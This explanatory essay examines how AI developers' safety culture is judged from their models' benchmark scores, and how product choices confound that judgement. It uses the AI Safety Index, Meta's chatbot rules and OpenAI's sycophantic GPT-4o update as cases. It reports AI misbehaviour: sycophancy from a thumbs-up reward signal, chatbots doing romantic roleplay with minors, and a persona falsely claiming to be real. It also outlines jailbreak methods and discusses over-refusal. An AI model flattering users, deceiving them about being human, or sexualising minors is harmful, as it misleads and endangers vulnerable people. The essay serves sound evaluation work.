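# Product Goals and Release Choices as Confounds When AI Developers' Safety Culture Is Judged by Their Models

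## What does it mean to judge a developer's safety culture by its models?

An AI developer's safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in the company's daily decisions, such as whether to delay a launch over a worrying test result or whether to listen to an engineer who raises a problem. Outsiders cannot watch those decisions, so many of them judge how seriously a company takes safety by questioning its models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They think better of a company whose model refuses to help with a weapon than of one whose model helps. But a model's answers also depend on which customers the company wants, how frank or cautious it wants the product to be, and whether it lets users download and alter the model.

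The phrase "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), brought it into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The group's 1991 report, INSAG-4, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give plant safety "as an overriding priority" the attention its significance warrants. The definition covers attitudes as well as procedures because the group thought staff could follow good procedures mechanically and still be unsafe. The group accepted that attitudes are intangible, but held that they have tangible effects and that assessors should learn to infer the attitudes from them.

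Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why it is hard to infer a culture from its products. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), he divided culture into three levels. Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see or hear, including products. Stated values are the goals and principles that an organisation professes. Underlying assumptions, which Schein considered the core of a culture, are beliefs that members hold so firmly that they no longer discuss them. He warned that artefacts are easy to observe but hard to decipher. In this scheme, a released model is an artefact and a published safety policy is a stated value. The core of the culture is what staff assume when a safety concern conflicts with a launch date, and an assessor can only infer those assumptions.

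### Why assessors use model behaviour at all

AI has caused too few catastrophes for anyone to compare companies by their accident rates instead. Smaller incidents are accumulating, but the parties often dispute the facts in court, and a company with more users will have more incidents at the same level of care. Safety researchers could also survey staff, as they do in hospitals and on oil platforms, but AI companies rarely open such surveys to outsiders.

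That leaves documents, which the companies write themselves. This limits the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk. The Institute sent a 35-question survey to the companies, not to their employees, and five answered. It cannot verify what companies claim, and it concedes that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture. It also concluded that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, which in Schein's terms makes the stated values a poor guide to the assumptions.

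Model behaviour looks like better evidence by comparison. Anyone with an account can put the same questions to every company's model and publish the results, and a sceptic can repeat the test. Some assessors explicitly draw conclusions about a developer from how its model behaves. The Future of Life Institute uses one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) because, it writes, strong performance indicates that "companies have invested in aligning their models". That may well be true, but it is an inference that ignores everything else that shapes a model's answers.

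### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot's answer depends on several parts, which the developer can change separately. The model's weights are billions of numbers, set during training, that turn a prompt into a reply. Part of training teaches the model to decline certain requests. The system prompt is a hidden set of instructions that the developer or a business customer places before the user's words to set a tone or forbid a topic. Filters are separate programs that screen the user's message before the model receives it, or the reply before the user does. Usage rules govern who may have an account and for what purpose, and the developer enforces them by closing accounts.

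The arrangements for outside testers show that these parts can be removed or tested separately. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gives some testers a "helpful-only" version, with neither the training against harmful answers nor the filters, while the deepest access at Google DeepMind is to a model with its safety filters off. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (an input built to get past safeguards) in a programme that covers its filters against harmful biological questions. Closing accounts is a separate measure, which Anthropic used in September 2025 after detecting what it described as a state-sponsored espionage campaign run through its coding tool.

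An outsider who receives a refusal usually cannot tell which part of the system produced it. With open weights, meaning parameters that the developer publishes for others to run and modify, the user receives the model without the developer's filters and account checks. Someone who tests only the weights may therefore mark down a developer that put most of its effort into filters.

### The traits that tests measure

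Assessors measure refusal more often than any other trait. A refusal rate is the share of a set of prompts that a model declines to answer, so it means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used. AIR-Bench 2024, one of the benchmarks in the index, has 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies, and it scores the share of requests that a model appropriately refuses. Helping with a request that the model should have refused is called harmful compliance.

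Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless or legitimate request, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer and the model refuses because of the word "kill". The XSTest benchmark tests for it, and its results should be read together with those from AIR-Bench. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest AIR-Bench score of the eight models with results in the index (0.94) and by far the lowest on XSTest (0.46). That pattern fits a model that declines too readily, but a ranking by refusal rates alone would have put it first.

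Jailbreak resistance is a model's ability to hold out when someone disguises a harmful request. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests against 30 known attacks each, including role-play, ciphers, requests wrapped in computer code and long coaxing conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best of the five models tested, but it withstood all 30 attacks on only 6 of the 100 requests. An automatic judge classed 80.76% of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals but only 54.26% as safe, so it classed at least 26% as both refusals and unsafe. This can happen when a model declines and then supplies the material anyway.

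Two further traits, dishonesty and sycophancy, have little to do with refusing. The MASK benchmark counts a model as dishonest when it gives in to pressure to contradict what it otherwise expresses as its belief, so a model can be wrong and still honest. MASK scores in the index run from 9.9 for GPT-5.5 to 58.6 for Mistral's Large 3, where lower is better. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered and agreed too much.

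### From scores to verdicts on companies

The summer 2026 edition of the index uses 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

Model tests count in only one domain, Current Harms, where they make up four of the nine indicators. The other five cover safeguards against fine-tuning (further training that can remove a model's refusals), watermarking, user privacy, safety incidents and military use. The experts could weight indicators as they liked, so there is no official figure for how much of a grade depends on model tests. The share is at most one sixth (about 17%), and would be about 7% if the nine indicators counted equally. The four test suites and the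 resulting grades compare as follows.

| Company | Model tested | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard (lower is better) | Current Harms grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C | C |
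| Meta | Muse Spark | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- | D- |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- | F |
| Mistral | Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F | F |

HELM Safety, a Stanford suite, combines XSTest with tests of jailbreaks, social bias and plainly harmful requests. TrustLLM scores six dimensions of trustworthiness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard includes MASK alongside tests of virology refusals and of agents under attack.

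The grades match these numbers only loosely. Alibaba's model has the best HELM Safety score, but the company's overall grade is a D-. Google DeepMind and xAI tie on three suites and xAI does better on the fourth, yet Google DeepMind gets a C for Current Harms and xAI an F. Judging by the experts' comments, this difference is mostly due to reported incidents with Grok's images. Meta has no benchmark results, so its D- must rest on the remaining indicators. Some of the numbers are also doubtful. Gemini scores 0.00 on the bias test within HELM Safety, and its average of 0.87 is correct only without that test. Including it would lower the average to 0.70.

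Open weights count both for and against a developer in the same domain. They are a risk under safeguards against fine-tuning, since users can modify the parameters and disable the protections. The Future of Life Institute records that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral released their frontier models with no tamper-resistant safeguards. Open weights also let people run a powerful model without sending their data to anyone, which counts as a merit under user privacy. There is no fixed weighting, so each expert decides privately how to balance the two. Publishing weights does not seem to ruin a grade by itself, since Z.ai has the same C- as Alibaba, which keeps its best model closed.

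Most readers never see this detail. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reported the result as a ranking with letter grades, with Anthropic first at "only a C+". Most of the grade concerns governance, disclosure and planning, but a reader could easily think it measures the company's products.

By contrast, the safety report of January 2026 uses only model behaviour as evidence. Ma and colleagues ran five language models through five benchmarks and averaged each model's "safe rate". On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, this was the share of correct answers, and on the other benchmarks it was the share of replies that an automatic judge classed as safe. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.59%, Gemini 3 Pro 88.06%, ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 82.09%, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 80.19% and Grok 4.1 Fast 66.60%.

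The order of that list depends heavily on one test, BBQ, so it is not a reliable ranking of how careful the developers are. Qwen3-VL matched GPT-5.2 exactly on the two benchmarks of refusal and forbidden instructions, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, but scored 45% on BBQ. Without BBQ, it would average 89.0%, second only to GPT-5.2 at 90.0% and ahead of Gemini at 85.3%. The team also disclosed that it had used another Qwen model to remove easy questions from BBQ and two other sets. The remaining questions were presumably hard for Qwen models in particular, so part of Qwen3-VL's low score may come from the selection.

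### Low scores without neglect

Suppose now that the tests were flawless. A developer could still lose points through product decisions that it took with every care.

A developer might want a chatbot with a permissive persona that swears, jokes about politics and treats its users as adults. AIR-Bench takes its categories partly from company policies, so a developer whose own policy allows more will lose points for answering requests it deliberately chose to allow. Ma and colleagues give "a more permissive response policy" and a preference for speed over safety as possible reasons for Grok's low score. The score is consistent with both explanations, though they would reflect quite differently on the company.

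Or the developer might publish its weights so that hospitals and universities can run the model on their own machines. The developer would then score badly on the fine-tuning indicator, regardless of how long its staff debated the release or how much testing preceded it.

Or a developer might retrain its model to reduce over-refusal, because the model keeps turning away nurses who ask about overdose thresholds. The boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses is never sharp, so the retrained model is likely to also answer some requests that a benchmark counts as violations. AIR-Bench contains no harmless prompts, so the change can only lower the model's score there. On HELM Safety, the change would earn some credit through XSTest, but that is only one of five tests.

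The index limits how much a product decision can hurt a company's score, because losing a full letter grade in Current Harms takes about 0.17 off an overall score that runs to 4.3. A ranking based only on model behaviour has no such limit. The error also runs in the other direction, since a company that gives safety little thought can easily raise its refusal rate by having its model decline anything that sounds alarming. Product decisions may thus act as a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the measured outcome, unless the culture itself produced the decision. A safe rate of 67% could come from a company where nobody asked what the model should refuse, or from one where people debated it for months and chose to refuse less.

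## Does a deliberate product choice say anything about safety culture?

What an outsider can infer about a company from a product decision depends on why the company made it. If a permissive chatbot has a low safety score, an outsider might dismiss the permissive design as a matter of taste or take it as a sign that nobody at the company puts safety first. Each reading is reasonable in some cases and badly wrong in others.

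### Three causal structures

Let C be the strength of a developer's safety culture, P how permissive the developer makes its product, and M the model's score on a safety test, where a higher score means safer behaviour. Assume that a better culture raises M and a more permissive product lowers it. These assumptions leave open how C and P are connected.

A deliberate product choice may have no connection to safety culture. Careful and careless companies might be equally likely to want a frank chatbot, perhaps because of the customers they happened to win early on. The choice would then add irrelevant variance to the models' scores, meaning differences that have nothing to do with culture. This variance would not favour either kind of company overall, but it would make comparisons less precise and give an unfair result to any company whose choice shifted its score a lot.

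Safety culture and product choices may share a cause. A founder who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated may hire people who agree, which weakens the culture, and may also ask for a chatbot with few restrictions. Market pressure can have the same effect, since a company that is losing users may both cut its testing time and loosen its model's restrictions. This is confounding in the strict sense, because the model's score then partly reflects the founder's preferences or the state of the market, and an assessor who attributes all of it to culture will misjudge the size of culture's effect. A shared cause can also produce a better culture alongside a more permissive product. For example, a founder who prizes open argument may encourage staff to object to launches and may also want a chatbot that will discuss anything.

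A company's safety culture (C) may also cause its product choice (P). For example, if staff at a company that gives safety little weight don't object when the sales team asks for fewer restrictions, the product becomes permissive. P is then a mediator, meaning that the culture affects the score through P.

An assessor who wants to be fair might compare only companies whose products are equally permissive. This is the right correction if permissiveness varies for reasons unrelated to safety culture, or if the two merely share a cause. If a company's safety culture determines how permissive its product is, the correction is a mistake, because it ignores one of the main effects of that culture.

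### An invented example

The size of these effects is easier to see with numbers. The following ones are invented and describe no real company:

M = 0.4C − 0.6P + e

C and P are standardised, so the average company has a value of 0 on each, and one unit is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). The term e covers everything else that affects the score, such as how capable the model is or how well the questions suit it. It has a variance of 0.48 and is unrelated to C and P. A company scores 0.4 higher if its culture is one unit better and 0.6 lower if its product is one unit more permissive.

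How well M tracks C depends on r, the correlation between C and P. The covariance of M and C is 0.4 − 0.6r and the variance of M is 1 − 0.48r, so the correlation between M and C is (0.4 − 0.6r) / √(1 − 0.48r). The table gives this correlation for three values of r. It also gives the best straight-line estimate of a company's culture when its model scores one point below average, first for an assessor who knows only the score, and then for one who also knows that the product is one unit more permissive than average.

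| Correlation of C with P | Correlation of M with C | Estimate of C from the score alone | Estimate of C from the score and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (careful companies make cautious products) | 0.63 | −0.56 | −0.60 |
| 0 (no relation) | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| +0.5 (careful companies make permissive products) | 0.11 | −0.13 | +0.20 |

A link between culture and positioning can make the test more useful. If careful companies tend to make cautious products, the score's correlation with culture is 0.63, compared with 0.40 if culture and positioning were unrelated. But the score mostly detects cautious products, so it will misjudge a careful company that makes a permissive one. If careful companies tend to make permissive products, the score is almost useless as a guide to culture. Once r passes two thirds, the correlation turns negative, and more careful companies tend to get lower scores.

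The last column helps show whether a permissive product excuses a company's low score. If culture and positioning are unrelated, it partly does, and learning about the product raises the estimate of the company's safety culture from −0.40 to −0.25. If r is −0.5, the product doesn't excuse the score at all, and if r is +0.5, the estimate is better than average. The model and its score are the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because of what the assessor assumes about how companies come to make permissive products.

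Suppose r is −0.5 because C causes P, and each unit of better culture makes the product half a unit less permissive. A unit of better culture then raises the score by 0.4 directly and by another 0.3 through the product (−0.5 × −0.6), for a total effect of 0.7. An assessor who held P fixed would find only the direct 0.4. If a common cause had produced the same correlation instead, the whole effect of culture would be 0.4, and a plain comparison of companies would give 0.7, which is too high.

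### Why a dozen developers cannot settle which structure holds

Only about a dozen companies build models near the frontier. With twelve companies, an observed correlation of 0.40 between M and C would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.79, which includes both 0.11 and 0.63. It would take about 80 companies to tell a true correlation of 0.63 from one of 0.40 with the reliability researchers usually ask for.

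Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the companies as independent. They hire one another's staff, copy one another's policies and compete for many of the same customers, so twelve companies provide less information than twelve unrelated ones would. The calculation also assumes an independent measure of C, which assessors don't have.

The hardest part of the problem is telling a common cause from a mediator, because the two can produce exactly the same correlations among C, P and M. Studying a thousand developers rather than twelve would not make this easier. An assessor could instead look at what happened to the product after a company's culture changed while the market stayed the same, for instance when the company replaced its head of safety. But a company that replaces its head of safety is usually changing several other things too.

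The link between product choices and safety culture also need not be the same at every company. One company may have loosened its model's restrictions because a rival did, and another because nobody on its staff thought to object. To judge a single company, it is therefore better to find out how it made the decision.

### Is a chosen policy an excuse?

People who take safety seriously disagree about what a model should refuse, including whether adults should be able to write explicit fiction with a chatbot. A company that debated the question and wrote down its answer has not been negligent, whatever it decided. If its model scores low because of that decision, the score reflects a disagreement with the people who wrote the benchmark. The nuclear advisers define safety culture by whether safety questions get the attention they warrant, and a company can give a question that attention and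 still decide to permit something.

But the same definition calls safety "an overriding priority", and outsiders can see whether it is one only when it conflicts with another goal. A product decision that weighs revenue against possible harm is such a conflict, and on Schein's account these conflicts reveal an organisation's underlying assumptions. If assessors set all such decisions aside as positioning, they can judge companies only on cases where safety required no sacrifice. A deliberate policy can also reveal more than an accident, because any company can overlook something, whereas a rule that several departments read and approved shows what all of them were willing to accept. Finally, any developer can excuse weak safeguards by describing them as part of its brand, which xAI's critics suspect it of doing with Grok.

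How much a product choice reveals probably depends on what harm the company could foresee and who would suffer it. A chatbot that swears at adults who asked for a rude chatbot does little damage, and it would be silly to infer much from it about the developer's attitude to biological weapons. When the people at risk are children, or adults too ill to judge what they are talking to, it is not much of a defence that the company made the choice deliberately.

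In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argued that people and organisations constantly trade efficiency against thoroughness because they never have time to be fully thorough. They skip a check because things look fine, or because a colleague will check later. This usually works, so they keep doing it. When it fails, investigators with the benefit of hindsight call the same shortcut an error.

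If Hollnagel is right, launching a product before testing it fully shows nothing about a developer's culture, because every developer does that. The culture shows in how the developer balances speed against thoroughness, whether anyone noticed the trade-off, and whether the company becomes more thorough when more people could get hurt. His principle fits decisions made under time pressure better than policies that pass through several departments, because the people who write and approve a long rulebook have chances to reconsider that an engineer facing a deadline does not.

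### How to tell a careful choice from a careless one

The obvious evidence to check first is the company's written reasons for the choice, provided that they date from before the launch. Reasons written after a scandal will be tailored to it. Even early reasons are weak evidence, since a legal department can justify almost anything. They are stronger evidence when they include a harm assessment that identifies who might be harmed, estimates how likely the harm is, and could in principle have led to a recommendation against the product.

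Recorded objections are harder to fake. In any large company, someone will have had doubts about a risky product, so if none were recorded, that suggests staff did not feel able to voice them. Whether the objectors could change anything matters just as much. If safety staff always get a meeting but never win the argument, the company has a procedure for hearing objections but does not give them much weight.

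Compensating safeguards show whether a company took responsibility for the risks its product choice created. A developer that wants a sexually explicit chatbot for adults can pay for reliable age checks, and one that wants a model to answer medical questions frankly can have doctors review the answers. A developer that loosens the product without adding safeguards benefits from the choice while its users bear the risk.

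Finally, a company may reverse a decision when evidence counts against it. Both the speed of the reversal and the source of the evidence matter. Withdrawing a feature because the company's own monitoring found a problem shows that it was checking for problems, but if the company acted only after a journalist called, the withdrawal may show only that it wanted to avoid bad press.

All of this depends on evidence from inside the company, which outsiders usually get only through a leak, a lawsuit or a voluntary admission. A company in litigation will tend to look worse than a rival that behaves identically but whose emails remain private. That caution applies to both decisions below, since a leak and a lawsuit revealed Meta's, while OpenAI described its own.

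### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed the contents of an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta confirmed was genuine. Its more than 200 pages defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable from the company's chatbots when building and training them.

Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could comment on a child's attractiveness, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. An exception to the ban on hate speech let it write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue. Horwitz (2025) reported in a companion article,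 *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, that a chatbot could also tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. According to the document, this was allowed because no policy required information to be accurate.

Meta had written detailed rules for what its AI could produce. For example, they allowed the AI to answer a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish, and they allowed an image of an elderly person being punched but not one showing gore. According to the document containing the rules, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist. The document also noted that the permitted outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the rules marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate.

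A document like this is better evidence of positioning than any benchmark, because it records what the company meant its models to do. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the contents grim. He also found it understandable but frustrating that Meta had kept the standards confidential, since such documents are some of the best descriptions available of how these systems should behave.

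Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Horwitz that the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children, and he conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. This may be true, since reviewers can easily skim 200 pages of examples. But the defence is awkward because it means that the lawyers, policy staff, engineers and ethicist all missed a mistake about sexual conversations with children. That is a milder criticism than saying that they all approved of it, but it still implies that they paid too little attention to the subject.

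#### What happened to the objections

More evidence came from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who accused Meta of failing to protect children on its platforms. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages that became public through the case in January 2026. The messages were written in early 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots.

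Safety staff had objected plainly. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual interactions, and asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for that.

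Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, apparently agreed with part of this. According to one employee, he thought that adults should not be able to create underage companions for romance, and that the chatbots should not have sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least. But according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed" and for a public message about choice and non-censorship. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

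This evidence is limited because the state's lawyers selected the documents, and none of those cited in the filing is by Zuckerberg himself. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and correctly pointed out that the messages show Zuckerberg ordering some restrictions. But Meta has not claimed in its reported replies that the messages are false. The messages at least suggest that the objections reached senior people and partly changed the outcome, but that the safety staff did not get parental controls, the main compensating safeguard they had asked for.

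About nineteen months after that refusal, Mosseri and Wang (2025), the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with Meta's AI characters. They also promised to show parents the topics of these chats, and said that Meta already used software to identify teenagers who claimed to be adults. Meta's general assistant would stay available to teenagers whatever their parents chose. The delay is hard to explain on technical grounds, since a company that already lets parents set time limits could build an off switch without much difficulty.

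#### What made Meta change

Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children in August 2025, after Reuters asked about the document. The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. If the passages were an error, Meta did not find it in the four months after that report. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and the company declined to share the updated document.

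Senator Edward Markey overstated the case in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* when he concluded from the timing that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". Meta paid Sinha and Davis to work on child safety, and they were evidently worried about it. The timing does support the narrower claim that their worries had less effect on the rules than one set of questions from a news agency.

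In September 2025 Business Insider obtained Meta's new guidelines for the contractors who train its chatbots. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* presents them as a response to the Reuters report. According to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), they prohibit romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and they prohibit giving minors advice about intimacy. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that Meta disclosed this quietly, in an update to an old blog post, days before the New Mexico trial was due to begin.

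Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, report that in August 2026 a judge ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. A jury had already imposed $375 million in penalties in March. Meta said it would appeal. According to Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026), the measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta has meanwhile kept adding its own controls. One from October 2026 shows parents the topics their teenagers raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, but not the conversations themselves, according to Infobae's *Padres y tutores ya pueden ver qué temas consultan sus hijos* (2026).

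These reversals are real, and they presumably make teenagers safer. But they are weaker evidence of safety culture than they appear, because nearly every one came after press reports or shortly before a court date. A company that had only changed its estimate of the legal risk would make the same changes as one that had changed its mind about safety.

The rules for adults changed less. Horwitz reports that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties after a stroke, died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. The chatbot had assured him that it was real and had given him an address. Four months later, it also told a Reuters reporter that it was real and proposed meeting. Meta declined to comment on the death, so it is unclear when the company learned of it or whether it ignored a warning. But the 200 pages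 of rules placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be human or proposing to meet people, and after the August revision chatbots could still engage adults in romantic roleplay.

#### Common cause or mediator?

Meta's case also shows that the causal structures are hard to separate, even with internal emails. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two people said that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious in launching companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this.

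One reading is that the chief executive's strong views on choice and engagement were a common cause, leading to a permissive product and also making it harder for safety staff to win arguments. Another is mediation, because the way Meta weighed safety against engagement in those meetings was its safety culture, and the meetings produced the rules. The two descriptions are nearly the same when the person who sets the tone of the product also decides which objections succeed. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone judging Meta, because the permissive rules are evidence about the culture on either reading. An assessor should not discount them as neutral branding.

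### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI shipped a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. No rule permitted this behaviour, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

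The cause was partly in training. OpenAI improves its chat models through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, so the new signal made the model more likely to agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

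OpenAI then reviewed the update. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

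OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision to trust good numbers over a vague unease fits Hollnagel's account. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and this approach had presumably worked well enough before. Many careful people who did not know the outcome would have made the same choice. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew of the risk, had written a standard against sycophancy and was adding a reward signal that an informed person could have expected to make it worse.

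The decision also reflects what OpenAI then counted as safety. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company treated personality as part of product quality and reviewed it less formally. OpenAI later said that sycophancy can raise safety concerns, including for people's mental health, and that many users were by then asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, gives the number of weekly users as 500 million. An outsider who set the chatbot's personality aside as product positioning would have separated product from safety in the same way OpenAI did, and missed the same problem.

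#### The reversal and its limits

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By its own account it acted on early usage and internal signals, so it was monitoring the model after launch. Reverting was also easy, because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. A developer that had published the weights could not have recalled them. The speed counts in OpenAI's favour, but a company that cared just as much might have moved more slowly under less favourable conditions.

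OpenAI's explanation improved over the following days. A post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), preserves the original version, in which OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is accurate but leaves out the testers. Willison (2025) had criticised this first statement as "relatively thin". He was much happier with the later, longer account and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails so that others can learn from it.

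In the longer account, OpenAI admits that testers had felt uneasy and that managers had launched anyway. The account deserves some trust because OpenAI could easily have omitted this, and few outsiders would have known. But it is still OpenAI's description of its own conduct, and no outsider can tell from it how forcefully the testers spoke or who overruled them. Meta's messages from 2024 are more candid in this respect because they were not written for the public.

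OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to consider letting volunteers try updates early. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. In Hollnagel's terms, the company is deliberately trading some speed for thoroughness. A promise is weaker evidence than a record of launches the company has stopped, but this one is specific enough for outsiders to check against later incidents.

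## Does a low refusal rate show weak safeguards or fewer needless refusals?

A model that refuses few requests may have weak safeguards, or its developer may have trained it to stop refusing harmless requests. The overall refusal rate can be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an assessor needs to know how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

### Moving the threshold or telling requests apart

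Deciding what to refuse is a detection problem. We can picture a model as scoring each request by how dangerous it seems and refusing those above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, since a novelist researching a murder may sound more alarming than a poisoner who words his question carefully. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the model will refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones.

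A developer that wants fewer refusals can raise the threshold for refusing, so that the model turns away fewer novelists but helps more poisoners. The developer can instead make the model better at distinguishing the two groups, which moves their scores further apart and can reduce both errors at once.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures the two things separately. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two groups of scores in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the standard formulas, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

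d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Youden's J is a simpler measure, which the statistician William Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950. It is H minus F, a model's refusal rate on prompts it should refuse minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 100 percentage points. The following invented figures show how each measure changes when a developer lowers the refusal rate by weakening safeguards or by reducing needless refusals. The overall rate assumes that half the test prompts are harmful.

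| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Overall refusal rate | d′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 50% | 2 | 68 |
| With a higher threshold | 69% | 7% | 38% | 2 | 62 |
| With better discrimination | 84% | 2% | 43% | 3 | 82 |

Both changes lower the overall refusal rate, but only the higher threshold lets more harmful requests through. Raising the threshold also lowered J slightly, although the model was just as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a weakness of J, because a model that makes this distinction well can still have a low J if its threshold is very high or very low.

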